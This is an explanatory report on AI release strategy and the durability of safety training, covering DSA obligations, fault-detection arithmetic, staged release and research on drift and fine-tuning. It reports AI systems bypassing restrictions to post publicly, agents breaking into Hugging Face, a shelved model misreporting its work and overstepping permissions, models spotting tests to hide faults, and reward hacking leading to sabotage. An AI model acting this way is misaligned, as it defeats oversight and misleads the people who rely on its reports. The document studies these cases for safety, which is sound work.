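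OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, according to Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* adds that the company must be more open about advertising, the design of its algorithms and its moderation decisions, and that it could be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. These duties require lawyers, analysts and auditors as well as moderators.

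This legal work increases all at once when a service crosses the user threshold. A service that grows from 44 million EU users to 46 million takes on the whole list of stricter duties, and tripling its audience later adds nothing to that list. Because the threshold is based on the number of users, not failures, a small chatbot that encourages delusions can stay below it while a much safer large one exceeds it.

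The rules were written for platforms and fit chatbots awkwardly. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and that the standard reporting templates do not always suit the service. How far the stricter duties apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, beyond web search, may depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only over the coming months.

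## When is it better to fix a fault before release, and when after?

A developer can leave a fault for users to find if they are likely to report it, it does little lasting harm and the repair is quick. Otherwise the developer should look for it before release, and the case for doing so gets stronger as the service grows. A small model with illustrative numbers shows why.

### Cases before detection and during repair

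Suppose a chatbot answers M messages a day and a fault occurs in a share r of its answers, so there are Mr cases a day. Users report a share d of the cases. The developer acts after k reports and then needs T days to repair the fault.

By the time k reports have arrived, about k/d cases have occurred. This number doesn't depend on M, because a larger service collects its reports sooner but after the same number of cases. The fault then continues for the T days of the repair, which adds MrT cases:

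total cases = k/d + MrT

Let r be 1 in 100,000, d 1%, k 50 and T four days.

| Messages a day | Time until 50 reports | Cases before detection | Cases during repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 days | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 billion | 12 hours | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

The developer finds the fault ten times as fast on the larger service, but that service still has five times as many cases. At 125 million messages a day, as many cases occur before the developer finds the fault as during the repair. Above that, most of the harm happens after the developer knows about the fault. At a billion messages a day, doubling the share of cases that users report would prevent 2,500 cases, while cutting the repair from four days to one would prevent 30,000. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, so one day is realistic when an older version without the fault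 exists.

The model assumes that 50 reports stand out, but they may not, since users complain about many things. Suppose users make b unrelated complaints per message. Over n messages, the number of these complaints varies by chance by about √(bn). If the new fault stands out once its drn reports reach three times that variation, the number of cases by then is

rn = 9b / (d²r)

M doesn't appear here either. But if one message in 10,000 draws an unrelated complaint, the fault has to occur 900,000 times before anyone can see it in the total number of complaints. If the developer sorts complaints by subject, and only one message in ten million draws an unrelated complaint that resembles those about the fault, 900 occurrences are enough.

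### The price of looking first

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before release, a developer needs about 3/r test messages, or 300,000 in this example. That number doesn't depend on the size of the service, and the same sample can reveal any other fault that is at least as common.

People would take 5,000 hours to read 300,000 answers at a minute each. The test finds the fault 95% of the time, so at 100 million messages a day it would prevent about 8,550 cases on average, or one for every 35 minutes of reading. At a billion messages a day, it would prevent about 42,750, or one for every seven minutes. AI graders would cut the reading time further.

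For rare faults, it can be better to wait until after release. Finding a fault that occurs once in 100 million messages would take 300 million test messages, or five million hours of reading. A service with a billion messages a day would have only about 5,040 cases before it fixed the fault, although it would need 500 days to collect its 50 reports. Spending 1,000 hours of reading to prevent each case makes no sense if the fault is a clumsy joke. But if each case could kill someone, the developer can't wait 500 days or rely on random testing, so it has to search deliberately where such a fault is likely.

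These figures overstate the benefit of testing if the test messages do not resemble real use. Replaying past conversations helps make them similar but does not guarantee it.

### Faults that users don't report

The term k/d grows very large when users have no reason to complain. If they report one case in 10,000, the fault occurs 500,000 times before the 50th report. At a billion messages a day, that takes 50 days. If they report one case in a million, the 50th report takes nearly 14 years to arrive.

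Reporting rates this low are plausible for faults that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, especially if the chatbot flatters only people who enjoy it.

Users also don't report faults they can't see. Someone whose assistant claims to have checked 200 invoices, but checked only 20, has no reason to complain until a mistake turns up.

A developer can make up for missing reports by running a classifier on every conversation. If the classifier catches 90% of cases, it will flag 50 after about 56 cases. But someone must first think of the fault and define it, so waiting until after release is least suitable for faults that are both new and pleasant to users.

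### Harm that a repair can't undo

A repair prevents new cases but does not undo old ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example. An internal model built to work alone for long periods was attempting a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. After an hour it found a way past its restrictions and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

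OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the challenge. The leak revealed a useful training trick and hurt nobody, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back a password or a recipe for a weapon.

When even one case of a harm is unacceptable, it doesn't matter how few cases would occur before the developer detected the fault. The developer has to make the harm impossible or limit who can cause it, for instance by blocking the subject or withholding the ability from most users.

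### The argument for learning from use

OpenAI is the best-known defender of gradual, or "iterative", deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden leap. It therefore thought it should practise for the leap by treating weak systems with great caution, which is the reason it gives for initially holding back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning how to make each one safe by watching people use the one before. Release also gives society time to adapt.

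The long-running model is good evidence for this view. Earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the difference, which staff noticed during limited, monitored use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

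If a test contains no situation that triggers a fault, making the test larger won't reveal it. A developer that will encounter such faults anyway would rather find them early, while models can do less damage. If the current model fails at rate r₀ and its replacement at a lower rate r₁, each day of delay also causes M(r₀ − r₁) failures that the replacement would have avoided. Such a delay would have harmed people who kept talking to GPT-4o about their delusions while a safer model was in testing.

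However, the users in OpenAI's example were its own staff, working under observation, and OpenAI replayed only a small set of tasks and published no rates. The episode is a strong argument for monitored use by a few people, but a much weaker one for release to the public, where nobody watches as closely and M is at least a million times larger.

### The argument for stricter tests

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, soon objected that the company's statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, also rejected OpenAI's account of that release, arguing that the caution was justified at the time and "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

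OpenAI accepts in its statement that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and says it might then test the model in secure settings or offer it only to trusted users. Neither side denies that developers learn from use, but they disagree about who has to prove what before a release.

The amount of testing needed before release depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a service with a billion messages a day will tolerate 1,000 cases of a fault daily, and a test of 300,000 messages finds none. The true rate could still be 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 cases a day. If critics have to prove danger, the developer can release the model, since nobody has seen it fail. If the developer has to prove safety, it needs three million test messages without a failure. A service a tenth of the size, with the same daily limit, would need only 300,000.

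In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's statement a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. If progress comes in leaps, experience with one model is a poor guide to the next, and the main argument for learning from use is much weaker.

*OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. OpenAI replied that government frameworks are necessary for setting broad standards. External verification would remove a conflict of interest, since a developer that sets its own safety threshold also earns the revenue if its model passes. But outside testers, like OpenAI's own, would miss faults that appear only in situations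 no test covers.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release is meant to provide the benefits of real use while M is still small. Suppose the larger service in the model first gives a new version 1% of its traffic, or ten million messages a day. The fault then occurs 100 times a day. It occurs 5,000 times before the developer has 50 reports and another 400 times during the repair, for a total of 5,400 instead of 45,000.

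However, collecting those reports takes 50 days. If the first stage lasts a week, the developer will have about seven reports when it opens the model to everyone. The other 43 arrive within about ten hours, the repair takes four days, and the total is 45,000 again. A short first stage therefore does not help with a fault like this one unless early users report a far larger share of cases than ordinary users do. If they reported 20% of cases, the developer would have its 50 reports after two and a half days and 250 cases.

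OpenAI's recent launches have had short first stages. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of 3 September 2026, OpenAI offered the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying users "over the coming days". That may be long enough to catch a glaring fault. The first users also differ from later ones. For example, a software company testing a model on its code will not find out how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

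Sometimes an outside party asks a developer to start with a limited release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, which knew the partners' identities.

OpenAI also staged Astra's release by ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. OpenAI then planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Unlike a trial week, this restriction protects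 people even if nobody reports anything.

OpenAI's tests before Astra's release were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks, with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, or 48% according to the launch announcement two days later. Astra never did, although even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

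A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so fixing faults just before public release can be too late. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the known incidents with agents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore added an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them.

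### Stopping before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

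Both faults are better fixed before release. Users can't easily report a false account of work they didn't watch, so d would be low. An agent that oversteps its permission may delete a file or send a message that nobody can take back. Holding the model back also did users little harm, since they only had to wait for the new abilities and still had GPT-6 Astra, which was better on both counts.

Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Training a model to persist when it meets an obstacle cures what OpenAI calls "laziness", but it can also lead the model to exceed its permissions. A developer that removed every risk of overstepping might end up with an assistant that gives up at the first error message. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often GPT-6.1 failed or what standard it had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell only slightly short.

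It is also unclear how much the test results alone decided the matter. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions, and it faced Uthmeier's lawsuit and a Senate hearing. But it gave up a new product the day before its annual developer conference, as Anthropic launched a rival model. In April 2025, OpenAI had given good test scores more weight than its expert testers' doubts. This time the tests measured the faults in question, and the company acted on the results.

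Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This implies a lower bar for internal use, where the summer's incidents began. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 and train it further for later versions.

The public waited seven weeks for a successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after OpenAI had resumed training with its models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1.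 Because OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the results don't show whether it was more honest than the shelved model, or by how much.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model recognises a share a of the tests and hides a fault in them, a developer needs about 3 / (r(1 − a)) test messages instead of 3/r. With a at 90%, the 300,000 messages in the example become three million, and if the model hides the fault in every test, no number is enough. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets an unchanged score as a decline.

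## How long does safety training last?

Safety training doesn't wear out with use, because conversations don't change a model's weights. If last year's model received last year's messages again, it would fail about as often as before. Its failure rate can still rise when users ask for different things or have longer conversations. Further training can also weaken the effects of earlier safety training, and a replacement model needs safety training of its own.

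A model can exceed its developer's limit on failures just because users' requests change. Suppose again that a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 2% of those about a delicate subject. If the developer's limit is 0.3% of all messages, the model exceeds it once the delicate subject makes up more than about 10.5% of traffic. The model's score on a fixed set of test prompts would stay the same.

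A measured failure rate can also rise because the developer has changed how it measures. OpenAI warns that its later figures on sensitive conversations may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its measurement tools keep changing. A developer can check for this by keeping its old graders and running them on new traffic. If they also find more failures, the change in grading isn't the explanation.

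### Why long conversations are harder

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules.

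Each new chat starts from the same weights, so any degradation during a conversation doesn't last and must come from the text that builds up. If the standing instructions are 1,000 words long, they make up half of what the model reads after 1,000 words of chat, but only 2% after 49,000. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The suggested cause was that the instructions had less influence as the rest of the text grew.

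That explanation fits written instructions better than habits trained into the weights. Those habits may weaken in long conversations because annotators mostly judged short ones. The conversations in Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 averaged almost four turns, so a reply at turn 200 comes far later than any those annotators saw.

Many tests of long conversations can't isolate the effect of length because the simulated user also becomes more demanding. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed plan, the models first overstepped a boundary after 9.21 turns on average, most often by promising that everything would definitely be fine. When the patients adapted to the models' weak points, it took 4.64 turns. But even the fixed plan escalated,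 so the ninth message may have been harder than the first. Testing this would require sending the ninth message at the start of a new chat.

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, used a design closer to this. They took 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, and inserted them at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, up to 200 turns in. Then 49 models and eight clinicians had to say which statements expressed such thoughts. The researchers scored them with a measure called F1:

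F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of alarms that were correct, and R is the share of real cases found. A model can't get a high score by raising an alarm every time, because P would fall.

Scores fell in every family of models as conversations grew longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both the start and turn 200. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at turn 200. A safeguard can therefore weaken over a conversation and remain better than the human standard, at least for recognising a statement. The study didn't test whether the models would also have replied well.

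The team tested 12 of the best models for up to 1,500 turns and found that the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in conversations designed to undermine the model's training. Repeating instructions doesn't change the weights, so most of the loss in the therapy transcripts can't have been permanent.

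### Conversations that pull a model out of character

Some subjects move a model away from its usual character much more than others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open models. It compared each model's average internal activity while playing hundreds of characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, with its average while answering as its usual self. The difference gave a scale for how close a model was to its usual character.

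The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B ended up calling the user, whose family was worried, "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

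The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a long conversation about a spreadsheet should do little harm, and changing the subject may reverse a model's drift. However, the latest message isn't independent of the earlier ones, because a user who has talked about delusions for an hour tends to send another message about them.

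When the researchers replayed the conversation while keeping Qwen's internal activity within its normal range, the model stopped supporting the user's delusions. The method required no new training or labels, but they tested it on only two open models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Persistent users can also push a model away from a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when users in medical dialogues kept raising other explanations, models became less confident in their first position and worse at recognising the right explanation when a user suggested it. This looks like the sycophancy that human ratings can encourage, spread over several turns.

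### Signs of distress that arrive one at a time

A person in trouble may never send a message that sounds like an emergency. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Over 21 turns in each scenario, a user asks for everyday help, such as a recipe or a reply to a friend, and mentions five worrying details in passing.

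The details came either all together in the last message or one at a time over the whole conversation. Both versions were 21 turns long, so length can't explain a difference between them. Two of the support workers set the minimum response they would expect, ranging from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They expected almost the same response for both versions.

The table shows how often each model's last reply met that standard, and how often it at least suggested support.

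| Model | Met the standard, details together | Met the standard, details spread out | Suggested support, details together | Suggested support, details spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

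GPT-5.5 still suggested support in most of the conversations where the details were spread out, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Peart and colleagues suggest that the gap between the developers may come from the companies' written rules, though the study's data can't confirm this. Anthropic tells Claude in its guidelines to protect users' interests and volunteer information they would want, whereas OpenAI tells its models in the Model Spec never to override what the user has asked for.

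Claude's lead calls for some caution because a Claude model graded the replies and may have favoured it. One researcher independently graded 80 replies and agreed closely with the model, but 80 replies is a small sample for detecting favouritism across six models. The team tested the models through a programming interface, with reasoning switched off and no standing instructions. ChatGPT has further safeguards, including the notes on earlier signs of danger that OpenAI introduced in May 2026, so it may do better than GPT-5.5 did in these tests.

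OpenAI's own results are much better. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Peart and colleagues used details that did not amount to a crisis, so their test measured something different. A model can respond reliably to an explicit mention of suicide at turn 100 and still miss five smaller signs spread over 21 turns.

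Reminders are the cheapest remedy for drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, where many drifted from their usual tone and identity. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably reset them, but a single reminder largely restored the intended tone. Judgment is harder to restore than tone. A reminder to watch for distress could make a model interrupt someone who has only mentioned one late night, so developers have to test it on harmless conversations too.

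### How later training undoes earlier training

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so any loss of safety training carries over into every new chat. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this loss can happen by accident. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on common public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5 for harm.

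Both models became more willing to help with the harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to do so. Qi and colleagues suggest this may happen because the new training overwrites the old, known as catastrophic forgetting, or because training a model to be as helpful as possible works against its tendency to refuse. They also found that people can deliberately remove safety training with far less data than the original training used.

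This kind of loss can happen when a business customises a model, for example as a tutor for schools, and tests only whether it has become a better tutor. It can also happen when developers update their own models, since each update adds more training. Someone who chats with ChatGPT can't cause it.

Later research helps explain why safety training can be so easy to disturb. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training, position by position through their answers. The training had mainly changed the first few tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. A language model gives a whole answer the probability

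P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

where each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. If the first few tokens say that the model can't help, the rest of a refusal follows naturally, even in a model without safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve a high refusal rate by changing little more than the opening.

That makes the refusal rate fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning on cheerful, direct answers lowers this to 80%, the share it doesn't immediately refuse rises from 1% to 20%, although most of the model's other behaviour has barely changed.

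Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried two repairs. They trained a model on answers that begin badly and then turn into a refusal, so it learned to recover. They also limited how far later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of an answer. Both made safety training more durable in their tests, and the second still let models learn new tasks. But a business that fine-tunes an open model can leave out either precaution.

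Poorly chosen training settings may account for much of the accidental damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data and varied settings such as the size and number of training steps. Better settings cut the share of unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. The team identified unsafe replies by searching for key words, which can misclassify an unusually phrased refusal. Still, the result suggests that a model can be customised without losing most of its safety training.

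### The pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), proposes elasticity as a more general reason why later training undoes safety training. Elasticity is the researchers' term for a trained model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained models on different numbers of examples of a desired behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then on examples of the opposite behaviour. Performance on the desired behaviour fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The tendency to return to pretrained behaviour was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

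Their theory treats a model as a device for compressing text. A model that gives a token a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so the better it predicts a body of text, the less space that text needs. New training disturbs the fit to all the earlier data, but not equally. In simplified form, their result is

loss of fit to safety data / loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of safety data

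If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data declines about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one much further. On this account, with ten times as much safety data, the model's fit to it would still decline about 1,000 times as much.

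The formula can't be used to calculate how many days or conversations safety training will last. It applies only when someone trains the model again, and it rests on simplified assumptions about how models store data. The training settings in Kim and colleagues' experiments made too much difference for size to be the only thing that matters. The experiments also used fairly small open models and trained them directly against the behaviour they had just learned, which is harsher than an ordinary update.

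The rapid early fall may also have a simpler explanation than elasticity. If each round of opposing training removes a tenth of the remaining good behaviour, a model at 90% loses nine points in the first round and one at 50% loses five. The losses then shrink each round in both models, without any special pull towards pretraining. This wouldn't explain why the amount of pretraining data matters, so elasticity may well be real, but the speed of the fall alone is weak evidence for it.

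### When a narrow lesson spreads

Besides reducing refusals, later training can change a model's behaviour on subjects outside the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws not disclosed to the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this sense.

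The wider change didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered, as if the model had learned to play a character who would secretly harm a user.

Research at OpenAI supports that interpretation and suggests that the damage can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that resembled characters, including a toxic one that strongly predicted the misaligned behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character, which may explain why that character is easy both to lose and to recover.

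Safety training may correct a model's behaviour only in situations like those used in the training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer that tested only its chat replies would have missed the remaining problem.

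More varied safety training worked better, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. A model told this still learned to cheat, but its cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour, presumably because cheating with permission didn't imply a bad character.

These results suggest that repairing a model takes few labelled examples but a lot of testing. One person can produce a few hundred examples in a few days. But developers will only discover that training on code has changed the model's answers about human rights if they also test subjects that nobody meant to change.

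### What a new model can inherit

When a developer replaces a model with one it has pretrained from scratch, the new model has different weights, so the developer has to repeat the safety training. The amount of human work this takes depends on how much of the old training material still applies.

Preference comparisons age worst. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, because each family of models has its own patterns. Suppose an old model's answers were often too short, and annotators usually preferred the longer of two. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. If the new model always writes at length, scoring by length doesn't help to choose between its answers, and may reward padding.

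Old comparisons still reflect what people prefer, but they become less useful because a new model rarely writes anything like the answers compared. If each new model made 30% of the remaining comparisons useless, for example, about 17% would still be useful after five models. No source gives the real rate. Lambert notes that the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented, though the repeated rounds of collection for early versions of Claude and for Llama 2 are consistent with it.

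Example answers last longer because they show a model what to write, regardless of what it would otherwise have written. Developers use them soon after pretraining. Written rules last longer still because they don't depend on any model's style. OpenAI uses its guides to sensitive conversations both to teach models and to track their performance before and after release. It also tested the notes it introduced in May 2026 with several models to check that they would keep working as its models changed.

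| Material | Value for a new model | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and guides | Mostly unchanged | Whether they cover new products and abilities |
| Test conversations | High at first | Whether the new model finds them too easy or recognises them as tests |
| AI graders | High | Whether they judge the new model's style of answer correctly |
| Example answers | Fairly high | Whether the new model already writes better ones |
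| Reward models | Lower | Whether they still predict people's choices |
| Preference comparisons | Lower, except for closely related models | Which ones still resemble the new model's answers |

Recorded decisions about what a chatbot should do remain useful after the comparisons that apply them to a particular model's answers go out of date. Replacing those comparisons is less of a problem than it was when people had to make them all, because AI judges can cheaply apply an old rule to new answers, though people still have to check a sample.

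### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can get worse over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found some large differences. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt cite the study when discussing the risk that RLHF introduces unexpected "model drift". But the study compared separate releases, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed between them, so the results can't show that RLHF caused the differences or that a fixed model gets worse over time.

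The most famous result, in the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can tell primes from other numbers.

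The researchers then added as many composite numbers. On this fairer test, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, so a large drop remained. They traced part of it to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. A model that skips the reasoning gives worse answers, but it may still be able to solve the problem with a prompt that makes it reason.

The programming test had a different flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The test counted the marks as errors, although a person could have copied the code without them. The change would have broken any software that ran the answers automatically, so it mattered to some customers, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

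The result most relevant to safety training was that GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% over the same months. GPT-4's change would be an improvement only if the extra refusals were for dangerous requests rather than legitimate questions on delicate subjects. To tell whether its values had held steady, OpenAI would have needed to specify beforehand which questions the model should answer, then count how often each version wrongly answered or wrongly refused.
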